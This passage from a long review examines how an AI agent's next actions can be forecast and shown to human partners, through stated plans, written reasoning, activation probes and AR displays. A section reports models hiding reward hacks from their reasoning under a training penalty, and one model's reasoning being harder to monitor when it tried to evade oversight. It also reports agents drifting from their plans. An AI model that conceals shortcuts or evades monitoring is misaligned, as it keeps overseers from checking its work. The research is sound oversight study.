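| Flights | 5 | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87 percent trusted the flawed plans, and the same share trusted the correct ones. He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the plans looked, since all of them were clearly structured and covered most of the request.

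Their scoring makes the result look somewhat cleaner than it is. They counted trust as misplaced whenever the plan scored below 5, although the credit card plan usually worked. They counted trust in the Japan plan as well placed, although the assistant nearly always went on to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. The clearest case is the currency task, whose plan put two transactions into one step. The assistant carried out only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. Someone judging by common sense would see both transactions listed and find nothing wrong, because spotting the error required knowing how the software turned steps into actions.

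Letting people edit the plans helped a little with that task, raising the success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But people also damaged plans that were already correct. In the alarm task, success fell from 89–95 percent to 75–82 percent. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models of 2026, so its error rates are weak evidence about current agents. People's readiness to accept a tidy list has probably changed less, and they may have fewer chances to learn caution as agents make fewer mistakes.

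### Reviewing plans for code and spreadsheets

Many coding agents now have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and proposes its changes before making any. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use it. Six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or approving plans with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans that they did not fully understand. One of the ten said repeated confirmation requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

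The researchers then built Waypoint, which displays the plan as a structured document in the code editor. It marks each assumption with the evidence behind it, lists the important decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected, and ends each phase with checks that the finished work must pass. Developers can comment on any part and send the plan back for revision. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents later carried out all 32 accepted plans without supervision.

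Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. With Waypoint, the developers felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent proceed. Fifteen of the 16 thought it helped them better understand what the agent would do, but their scores on a short quiz did not differ significantly. The quiz had only three questions and 16 people took it, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. Even so, the developers' confidence rose without any measured rise in their knowledge, which is a reason to be wary of judging a display by whether users like it.

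Agents kept 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added to the Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans. Six of the seven broken commitments in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. Waypoint instructs the agent to run its checks and record the evidence, so those instructions probably explain as much of the difference as the review does. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, as did 16 made without any plan. One of the 32 passed even though the agent had stopped after the server work and left out the planned web and mobile changes. A person relying on that plan would have wrongly expected the agent to make those changes.

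In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison at Microsoft with 24 spreadsheet users. With plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and then proposed at most seven steps, whereas without it the agent started work immediately. Only ten people changed the first plan they saw, two of them by editing it directly. The finished workbooks were similar, but participants preferred plan mode on almost every measure of creativity and collaboration.

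Most of the requirements that plan mode drew out came from its questions. On average, participants stated 4.1 requirements in reply to questions and 0.7 after seeing the plan. Kumar and colleagues did not test the questions and the plan separately, so it remains unclear how much the plan helps on its own. In both 2026 studies, people read the plan before the agent started and did not work beside it. They could take several minutes to make a decision, while a cook in the ring kitchen has only a second or two.

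### When the written reasoning leaves something out

A plan is often too general to reveal the next action. The reasoning a model writes just before acting is more specific, but it can omit what leads to the action.

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more common.

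Under the penalty, the model could improve its score by either not taking shortcuts or not writing about them, and the second was apparently easier to learn. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled ($1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$). In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

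This was a small run, separate from any production model, and it concerned shortcuts that training was meant to discourage. Nobody has a similar reason to penalize a cooking agent for writing "upper route". But if a company trained an agent on user ratings, and users preferred reasoning that sounds confident, the agent could learn to leave out its doubts about the route, which a partner would want to know about.

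Reasoning can also mislead without such a penalty. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes a test in which models were asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. A built-in bias towards one answer seems to have determined the response, with the argument coming afterwards. The rate of contradictory answers reached 13 percent in one production model, but was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. These figures cover only one kind of contradiction in question answering, so they do not give the error rate for predicting an agent's next action.

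How far people can trust an agent's written reasoning depends partly on whether the model needs it to reach a decision. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25* summarizes research at Google that distinguishes reasoning written afterward to explain an answer from reasoning that carries out the computation. On a sufficiently hard task, the model cannot reach the answer without writing down intermediate steps, so those steps have to contain much of what determines the answer. But a capable model could choose between two corridors without writing any reasoning, so whatever it did write might have little to do with the choice.

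Researchers disagree about how faithfully a language model's written reasoning reflects the way it chooses its actions. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that work by their team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that written reasoning is often unfaithful. OpenAI likewise described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last. The warning was borne out by its later Astra model, whose reasoning, according to TNW (2026), was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that Astra can accomplish much more without written reasoning and has more control over what it writes. As models improve, they will be able to choose more of their actions without writing anything down, and their written reasoning will be a weaker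 guide to those actions.

### Predicting the next tool call from inside the model

A model's activations are available even when it writes nothing. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on a model's activations after it had read a prompt but before it answered. The probes predicted features of the whole response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, a character's choice in a story and the final answer to a multiple-choice question. The model had therefore computed something about text it would write much later, even though it was trained only to predict the next word fragment, or token.

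One useful thing to predict about an agent is whether it is about to call a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built pairs of requests that differed in a single verb. The model called a tool when the verb was "write" and answered directly when it was "discuss". They examined the model's activations and found that the surrounding instructions made a tool call the default, and that verbs like "discuss" activated features that suppressed it. Because the decision depends on so few features, it should be comparatively easy to read from the activations.

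*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a linear probe to estimate the probability $p$ that a task needs a tool from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. If $p$ is below a threshold, a program starts the model's answer with "I can solve this directly without using a tool," and the model continues from there. The probe's estimate is used to steer the agent and isn't shown to people. It also concerns whether the task needs a tool, which may differ from whether the agent would have called one.

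*SPORK* (2026) forecasts which tool the agent will use by running a branch of the agent ahead of itself. Just after the model produces its first token, a program makes a copy of the text so far, adds the opening of a tool call and lets the model complete it. Meanwhile, the original continues its reasoning. This is closer to the simulation method than to a probe, but it needs no world model, because it asks for only one action. The researchers compared the branch's tool with the one that the model, Qwen3-32B, later chose on its own:

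| Benchmark | Correct tool, forecast at the start |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 99.6% |
| BFCL | 99.2% |
| GAIA | 98.3% |
| BrowseComp | 83.7% |
| tau2-bench | 74.6% |

High scores mean less when an agent has few tools or nearly always uses the same one, since a fixed guess would also do well. Predicting the arguments of the call, such as the words of a search, is a harder test. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the branch matched the arguments exactly in only 7.6 percent of cases at the start of the reasoning, 61.0 percent after 80 percent of it, and 97.5 percent at the end. A partner could therefore learn early that the agent will search, but not what it will search for until shortly before it does.

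Forcing the branch to call a tool also hides the possibility that the agent will not call one. In 11 turns on tau2-bench, the original model called no tool, but the branch produced a call each time. *SPORK* treats this as an advantage because the model should have made nine of those calls, but all 11 were wrong as forecasts of the agent's behaviour. A display could avoid this by first using a probe to estimate whether a call is coming, then using the branch to name the tool. *SPORK* uses the forecasts only to save time by starting tools early.

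Forecasts several steps ahead are much weaker, as the earlier results from a language model navigating a grid showed. Activations may also be unavailable in time to make a forecast. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* obtains them while the model reads the prompt, which requires no extra run. But in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which used probes to detect faulty tool calls, the fast software that ran the models gave access only to the last layer. To get the other layers, the researchers had to feed each prompt and finished response through a second copy of the model. That works for research, but it produces the reading too late to predict the response.

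### Choosing what to show

The sources differ in how easily a person can use them, how they go wrong and when they become available:

| Source | What the person can read | How it can mislead | When it is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | A short list of steps | The plan may be flawed, or the agent may depart from it | Before the first action |
| Written reasoning | Prose, often long | It may omit what determines the action | As the model writes, before each action |
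| Probe on activations | A label and a probability | It may read information the agent does not use | Before the model writes, if the software gives access |
| Forced tool call | A tool and its arguments | It assumes a tool call, and early arguments are often wrong | Soon after the model starts writing |

A stated plan is the most practical starting point for a person with little time, because it covers many actions in a few lines. In the ring kitchen, an agent could write "upper route" once per trip. A paragraph of reasoning before every move would be unreadable at five steps a second. The other sources are better used to check the plan. If the stated plan is to answer from the files already open but a probe gives a high probability of a web search, a program could flag the disagreement. It would still have to find out which forecast was right, because the probe may be wrong.

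### When to issue a new plan

Coding agents often depart from their plans. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) measured this on two collections of real software problems, where agents were supposed to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, fix it and check the result. Without live monitoring, 86 percent of runs on one collection and 78 percent on the other showed some drift in behaviour. The study scores how closely a run follows the plan as

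$$PC = \sqrt[3]{PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF}$$

where $PPC$ falls when the agent skips a phase, $POC$ when it does things out of order and $PPF$ when it does things outside the plan. For example, a run that scores 1, 1 and 0.5 has an overall score of 0.79. Successful runs scored higher than failed ones on average, but some of them also contained work outside the plan, and the researchers judged that this work was probably productive.

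*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by four models with eight variations of the plan. It found that reminding agents of the plan at intervals can reduce violations and improve results, but that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. Holding an agent to its stated plan therefore makes its actions easier to predict, but if the plan is bad, the agent will also perform worse.

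Because agents drift from their stated plans in most runs, people would soon learn to ignore an alarm that sounded at every departure. Felder and colleagues propose a narrower rule for software, which requires the agent to get new approval when the scope, the assumptions or the supporting evidence changes. In a shared task, the agent should also issue a new plan when the change affects what its partner is about to do. In the ring kitchen, for example, the person in the lower corridor can carry on if the agent pauses on the upper route, but needs to know at once if it turns round.

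An agent may not report that it has changed its plan, so a behaviour predictor can check for this by treating the stated plan as one strategy and "unknown" as another. Suppose a coding agent's plan names three files, and the predictor starts with a probability of 0.90 that the agent is following it. An edit to any other file has a probability of 0.02 if the agent is following the plan and 0.20 if it is not. One such edit lowers the probability that the agent is following the plan to 0.47, and a second lowers it to 0.08. A program could ask the agent for a revised plan after the first edit and remove the old plan from the display after the second.

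A coding agent can then stop until someone approves the new plan. But an agent that stops in a corridor of the ring kitchen blocks its partner, so it would do better to announce the new route and keep moving.

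## How early and how accurate a prediction must be

When an agent announces a new route, its partner needs enough time to respond. Each stage between the prediction and the response uses up some of that time:

$$T_{\text{compute}} + T_{\text{display}} + T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} \le T_{\text{horizon}}$$

Here $T_{\text{horizon}}$ is the time from the latest situation in the predictor's input to the moment the predicted action takes effect. The system uses the first part of this time to compute and display the prediction. The rest is the lead time, in which the person has to notice the prediction, decide what to do and do it.

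Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Visual Gym*, measured the computing delay of AI assistants that watch someone cook, do household chores or change phone settings and give advice along the way. If an assistant takes $\ell$ seconds to answer and each step of the simulation represents $\Delta$ seconds, its advice arrives

$$d = \lceil \ell / \Delta \rceil$$

steps late, rounded up, and the user carries on in the meantime. In the household tasks a step represents 1.2 seconds, so an answer that takes three seconds arrives three steps late. With this delay included, the assistants were often too slow to prevent errors. The users were simulated by language models, so the result reflects the assistants' delays but not people's reaction times.

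In the Overcooked games run by Wang and colleagues, each step lasts 0.2 seconds. A predictor that took 0.25 seconds would be two steps late, so only the last of its three forecast actions would still be in the future. A language model that took two seconds would be ten steps late.

### Three steps ahead in the ring kitchen

Wang and colleagues chose a slower pace than earlier studies to give participants more time. The three predicted actions take effect 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds after the situation the predictor bases them on. Even if the predictions were computed and displayed instantly, the person would have at most 0.6 seconds before the last one takes effect.

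A forecast of only a few arrows can still help because it may reveal a longer plan. In one of the researchers' examples, the forecast "right, right, up" suggests that the agent will put the ingredient it is holding into the top left pot. In the ring kitchen, "up" can appear as the third arrow while the agent is still picking up its onion, 0.6 seconds before it sets off along the upper route.

Suppose the person is about to enter the same corridor, and the agent keeps pushing forward if they meet. The table shows how many steps the person's four-step journey then takes, depending on how long the person needs to respond:

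| Time to respond | Without a forecast | With "up" shown 0.6 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 8 steps | 4 steps |
| 1.0 seconds | 10 steps | 7 steps |
| 1.4 seconds | 12 steps | 9 steps |

Only the fastest person avoids the wrong turn, but the others start correcting it 0.6 seconds sooner and save three steps. A forecast with a short horizon can therefore help even people who take longer than that horizon to respond. This may partly explain why teams scored higher with forecasts in four of the five layouts.

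The same 0.6 seconds would rarely be enough to stop an action, because the person's whole response must fit within that lead time. If the third arrow shows the agent about to put the wrong ingredient into the pot, a person who takes one second to respond is too late to prevent it.

### How quickly people respond

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports that people typically take three or four actions a second in Overcooked, while its agents take ten. But people often plan several moves in advance, so they can press keys faster than they can respond to something new.

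Researchers have extensively studied how people respond to warnings from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases from the literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a system designed for the average driver would give them too little time.

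People also need time after they first react to complete their response. In the experiment reported in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The fastest reaction took 1.95 seconds.

Liang and colleagues therefore recommend adding a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time. The studies they reviewed suggest allowing 5 to 15 seconds in total, with an average of 2.65 seconds for the takeover and 6 seconds for the buffer. Real cars may give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars asked the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. The researchers judged such short warnings a significant risk, and the Overcooked forecast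 reaches only about as far ahead.

An Overcooked player is already watching the screen with both hands on the keys, so they should respond faster than a driver who has been watching a video. If the player needs one to three seconds, the prediction must reach 5 to 15 steps ahead, plus enough steps to cover any computing delay. A warehouse worker who has to look up from another task may need as long as the driver.

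A warning can also come too early. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* reports that drivers took over faster when the two warnings were five or seven seconds apart than when they were three or nine seconds apart. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm. A cook who learns the agent's route ten seconds in advance has to remember it while doing something else, and the agent may change course before then.

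### Slowing the agent down

A forecast of a fixed number of steps covers more time if the agent acts more slowly, even with the same predictor. Three steps last 0.3 seconds at ten actions a second and one second at three actions a second.

*Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) reports two studies of how an agent's pace affects teamwork. Both used the same Overcooked policy. In the first, the agent acted on every frame of the game. In the second, it waited between actions for intervals sampled from games that people played together. After exclusions, the data covered 91 people who played with the fast agent, 85 with the slowed one, and 62 pairs of people. Everyone played 20 rounds.

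The researchers compared the mixed teams with the better of two alternatives, a pair of people or a pair of agents:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{X_{\text{person and agent}}}{\max(X_{\text{two people}},\; X_{\text{two agents}})}$$

where $X$ is the average number of soups delivered. This ratio was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slowed one. The increase is hard to interpret, because slowing the agent also reduced what two agents could deliver together, which lowers the denominator. At human pace, pairs of agents did about as well as pairs of people, and mixed teams still delivered fewer soups than either. Roessling and colleagues conclude that slowing the agent did not improve overall team performance.

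Slowing the agent changed how the teams divided the work. With the fast agent, people did more of every job than their partner. With the slowed agent, the roles were clearer, and the agent did more of the onion placing while people did more of the plating and delivering of soup. A measure of how evenly the partners shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39.

People may have coordinated better because they had more time to see what the agent was doing. But the agent had trained only with partners who acted as often as it did, so working at full speed with a slower person also put it in unfamiliar situations. The study cannot separate these explanations, and its participants saw no forecasts. A team that wants longer lead times but also a fast agent could try slowing the agent only near branching points, where its route matters to the person.

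### How errors add up

A longer horizon gives the predictor more chances to be wrong. If each action has probability $p$ of being predicted correctly and errors are independent, the chance that all $L$ actions are right is $p^L$:

| Accuracy per action | Three actions | Five actions | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 8% | less than 1% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
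| 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% |

If each arrow were right 60 percent of the time, the accuracy measured with people in Matrix, only 22 percent of the three-arrow forecasts for the self-play agent would be entirely right. Chung and colleagues predicted MuZero's next five actions with 87 percent accuracy, which implies about 97 percent per action. Even at that level, a forecast covering the three seconds that a slow cook might need would be entirely right only 63 percent of the time.

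The table assumes that errors are independent, which is only roughly true. Errors often cluster, for example when the predictor chooses the wrong route, and then a larger share of whole forecasts is right than the table suggests. But later actions are usually harder to predict than the first, which lowers that share. For the language model navigating a grid, accuracy over five actions was 7 percent, compared with the 13 percent expected if errors were independent.

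For longer lead times, predicting the strategy is therefore more practical than extending the row of arrows, because a strategy prediction can be right despite a pause.

### Recognising an action and anticipating the next

A predictor can also achieve high accuracy by describing what the agent is already doing. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) measured this using pairs of language-model agents that did household chores together in a simulator, one as a robot and the other as a human. Whenever an agent planned its next action, it also predicted its partner's. The partner was usually in the middle of an action, so the researchers scored each prediction in two ways. The lenient score accepted either the partner's current action or its next one, while the strict score accepted only the next one.

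For example, an agent that sees its partner walking through the living room might predict that the partner will go to the table. The lenient score counts this prediction as correct even if the partner is already walking to the table and its next action will be to put down a cup. Strict scoring reduced accuracy in predicting the type of action by an average of 36.5 percent relative to lenient scoring. The best result for the agent playing the robot fell from 55.5 to 35.4 percent.

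The choice of score also affects how much seeing a partner's actions appears to help. Letting one of the models, Llama 70B, see what its partner was doing raised its lenient score by about 14 points but its strict score by only about 7. When the agents already knew where everything in the house was, seeing the partner still raised the lenient score but did not improve the strict one.

The agents were less successful in 15 of 16 comparisons when they predicted what their partner would do. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents acted on their predictions too soon and left jobs undone because they expected the partner to do them. For one model, DeepSeek V3.2, the loss shrank from 7.1 to 2.4 percentage points as the robot's lenient accuracy rose from 27.9 to 49.0 percent. The other models did not show such a clear pattern. Asking for predictions also made the prompts longer, which may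 have contributed to the loss. Still, a person who relies on an inaccurate prediction could make the same mistake, for example by leaving a soup for an agent that never comes to collect it.

Easy cases can also inflate the accuracy of Overcooked predictors. Suppose an agent takes nine steps along corridors, where it can only keep going, for every step at which it chooses between two routes. A predictor that gets every corridor step right and guesses the route by tossing a coin is 95 percent accurate, but the agent's partner learns nothing useful from it. Researchers can avoid this problem by separately reporting accuracy for forecasts made just before the agent chooses a route.

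### Calibration

A person deciding whether to act on a forecast also needs to know how certain it is. A predictor is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its forecasts that prove right. To measure this, an engineer sorts the forecasts into groups of similar confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

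where $N$ is the total number of forecasts, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that were right. Suppose a predictor makes 100 route forecasts with 90 percent confidence and gets 75 right, then makes 100 with 60 percent confidence and gets 60 right. The error is $0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.075$. The average hides the fact that the problem lies entirely in the confident forecasts, which are the ones people are most likely to act on.

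A forecast can be well calibrated but uninformative. If the agent takes each route half the time, a display that always gives the upper route a probability of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score reflects both calibration and informativeness, and lower scores are better. It is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability of the upper route and $y$ is 1 if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise. The uninformative display scores 0.25, while a predictor that gives its chosen route a probability of 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09.

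Calibration can also fail when the partner changes. If the predictor for the self-play agent in Matrix had kept the 76 percent average confidence that suited AI partners, it would have been 16 points too confident with people. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chung and colleagues report calibration, so it is unclear whether people could have relied on their predictors' probabilities. An engineer who wants to display percentages should check their calibration in games with people.

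### Warnings about rare events

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false warnings if the event is rare. Suppose the agent is about to cause a collision at 1 percent of moments. The detector gives a warning at 90 percent of those moments, but also at 5 percent of the others. In 10,000 moments, it gives 90 true warnings and 495 false ones, so the share that are true is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = 0.15$$

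or 15 percent. To make half the warnings true without missing more collisions, an engineer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent. If the event occurred half the time, as the upper route does in the ring kitchen, the original detector's warnings would be true 95 percent of the time.

The share of correct judgements, which human-factors researchers call reliability, hides this problem. The detector is right 95 percent of the time, but one that never gave a warning would be right 99 percent of the time.

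*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) assessed a US air traffic control program that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. The program's reliability was above 72 percent when the assessment included a large number of aircraft pairs for which the program had correctly given no warning, and below 39 percent when it left out all such pairs. An Overcooked study could likewise raise its reported reliability by counting every moment when nothing was about to happen.

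### The 70 percent figure

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon tried to find the reliability at which an imperfect aid stops helping. They combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an aid. They scored each comparison from −2 to 2, depending on whether performance was significantly better or worse with the aid. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 77 percent. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than improve it.

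Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including studies and measured the size of each effect, not only whether it was significant. Using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they put the crossing point at 65 percent, with a much wider interval of 39 to 72 percent. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. In one visual search experiment, an aid that was 67 percent reliable helped greatly, while aids that were 60 percent reliable did serious harm in some comparisons from a flight experiment.

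Only two of the 12 studies found harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, the crossing point could not be estimated. The share of warnings that were true did not predict whether an aid helped.

In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked students to sort shapes into two categories, sometimes with an automated suggestion. When the suggestions were right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, the students gave their correct answers more slowly than with no aid. This fits the idea that a poor aid can do harm, but the experiment tested only two levels of reliability, 50 and 82 percent, so it cannot show how reliable an aid must be before it helps rather than harms. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep relying on an aid that is less than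 about 75 percent reliable even when they would do better to ignore it.

The figure probably does not apply to strategy prediction, because Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could see all the information available to the aid. A cook cannot see the agent's activations or remember thousands of its earlier games, and so may learn something new even from a mediocre forecast.

The ring kitchen shows how the required accuracy depends on the task. A person who knows nothing about the agent's route picks the wrong corridor half the time, and each wrong choice costs at least three steps. If the person follows a forecast that is right with probability $q$ and spends $c$ steps reading it, the average saving is

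$$3\,(q - 0.5) - c$$

If reading the forecast takes no extra time, any forecast that is right more than half the time helps. If reading takes one step, or 0.2 seconds, the forecast must be right more than 83 percent of the time. If it takes a step and a half, even a perfect forecast saves no time. For someone who responds slowly and loses six steps at each blockage, a forecast that takes one step to read must be right more than 67 percent of the time. The best time to show the forecast is while the person is waiting for a soup, when reading it doesn't delay them.

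### Choosing when to warn

A predictor usually becomes more accurate as the action approaches, but waiting leaves the person less time to respond. Suppose the agent will act eight steps from now and each step lasts 0.2 seconds. The predictor starts at even odds, and each step it observes doubles the odds in favour of the right strategy. If the person needs one second to respond, the predictor can observe three steps before warning them, and its confidence reaches 89 percent. If the person needs 1.4 seconds, it can observe only one step, and its confidence reaches 67 percent.

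Air traffic controllers face the same choice over longer periods. Rein and colleagues describe one system that uses the speed and heading of aircraft to warn of conflicts two or three minutes ahead. A second system also uses flight plans and predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. This gives controllers more time to plan, but they generally think the system produces too many false or unnecessary alerts. In the engineering study that Rein and colleagues reanalysed, a correct warning that came too late counted as a miss. Tests of strategy predictors could use the same rule, with the deadline based on how long people take to respond.

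How confident the system should be before giving a warning depends on the cost of each kind of error. If a missed event costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$ and the person can always respond in time, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a collision delays the team by 20 seconds and a false alarm delays it by one second, the system should give a warning whenever the probability of a collision is above 4.8 percent. Many of these warnings will be false alarms, but giving them still saves time on average. The predictor must be well calibrated, because if it gives a probability of 5 percent to a collision whose true probability is 1 percent, the system will give a warning when it shouldn't.

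If people can respond in time in only a share $r$ of cases, a warning prevents less harm, and $r\,C_{\text{miss}}$ replaces $C_{\text{miss}}$ in the formula. With $r$ at one quarter, the threshold in this example rises from 4.8 to 16.7 percent. If people always responded in time, the detector that gave 90 true warnings and 495 false ones would save the team 1,800 seconds and lose it 495 to false warnings. If they responded in time in only a quarter of cases, it would save 450 seconds and still lose 495, so the team would do better without it.

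## Showing the prediction to the human partner

Even when a prediction is correct and arrives in time, the cook has to take it in while moving around the kitchen. How long that takes depends partly on the prediction's form. The prediction that the agent will take the upper route could be presented as a few arrows on the floor, the words "upper route" beside the agent, a line drawn all the way to the pot, or a spoken sentence.

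### What each form leaves to the person

| Form | In the ring kitchen | What the person still has to work out | Attention it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows for the next steps | "Up, up, right" in front of the agent | Where the agent is heading, and what it will do after the last arrow | A glance, repeated often because the arrows keep changing |
| Named strategy or goal | "Upper route" | Which squares the agent will use, and when | One glance per trip, once the person knows the names |
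| Projected path | A line from the agent to the pot | When the agent will reach each part of the line | A longer look, and the line may hide other things |
| Spoken message | "Taking the upper route" | The same as for a named strategy, from memory | No looking, but one to three seconds of listening |
| Written message | The same words in a corner of the screen | The same as for a named strategy | Reading, with the eyes off the kitchen |

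The best form also depends on what the agent is about to do. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, note that speech can quickly convey an abstract action such as "I will rotate the table" but describes the angles of every joint in a moving arm poorly. An animation of the arm shows everything but takes as long to watch as the movement itself. A continuous trail of every position looks cluttered, and a line that traces only the hand leaves out the elbow, which might hit something. Rosen and colleagues offered a looping animation and a trail of widely spaced arm positions.

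### Drawing the robot's path in the room

Augmented reality (AR) overlays computer graphics on a person's view of their surroundings, usually through a headset. It can show the AI teammate's predicted action where it would happen, so the person does not have to match locations on a map to the room.

In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged 14 movements in each of three conditions. In two conditions, people viewed the planned movement on a headset or a monitor while the real arm stayed still. In the third, they had no forecast, so they watched the arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

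| What people saw | Correct judgements | Average time per judgement | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned movement, through a headset | 76% | 12.0 seconds | 35 |
| Planned movement, on a monitor | 66% | 19.4 seconds | 42 |
| The arm moving, with no forecast | 60% | Not comparable | 37 |

People were 38 percent faster with the headset than with the monitor. The 2017 paper gives this as 62 percent, which the 2019 version corrects. People were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than with no forecast, so they can have the right information in front of them and gain little from it. Everyone did the task without a forecast first, so practice may explain part of the headset's advantage over no forecast. The comparison between headset and monitor is fairer because their order alternated. Even with the headset, people misjudged about a quarter of the movements. Twelve seconds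 is reasonable for approving a plan in advance, but an Overcooked agent takes 60 steps in that time.

*Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment closer to the ring kitchen, where a person and a robot compete for space. Wei (2019) describes the set-up in seminar slides of the same title. Sixty people had eight minutes to make as many strings of beads as they could at workstations they shared with a flying robot. If the robot came to their station, they had to move at least two metres away and wait until it left. Someone who knew its next stop could avoid the interruption by working elsewhere.

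All 60 participants wore a headset, and four of the five groups saw graphics in it. One group saw the robot's route as lines between stopping points, with arrival and waiting times. Another saw a large arrow along the robot's planned path, a third saw the robot as a flying eye that looked where it was going, and the fourth saw a radar-like display of the robot's current position. According to Wei, the first three displays made people significantly more efficient than no graphics did, and the route with times conveyed the robot's intentions most clearly. Only the radar showed where the robot was without showing where it would go, which suggests that people benefited from the advance notice and not just from being able to locate the robot. But with about 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the radar.

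A newer experiment held the information constant and varied only where people saw it. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot in a cluttered room. The robot searched for word-puzzle stations, and the person followed to do the puzzles. Half the participants wore AR glasses that drew the next 4.5 metres of the robot's path as red arrows on the floor, with a small map in the corner of the view. The other half saw the same arrows on a phone map.

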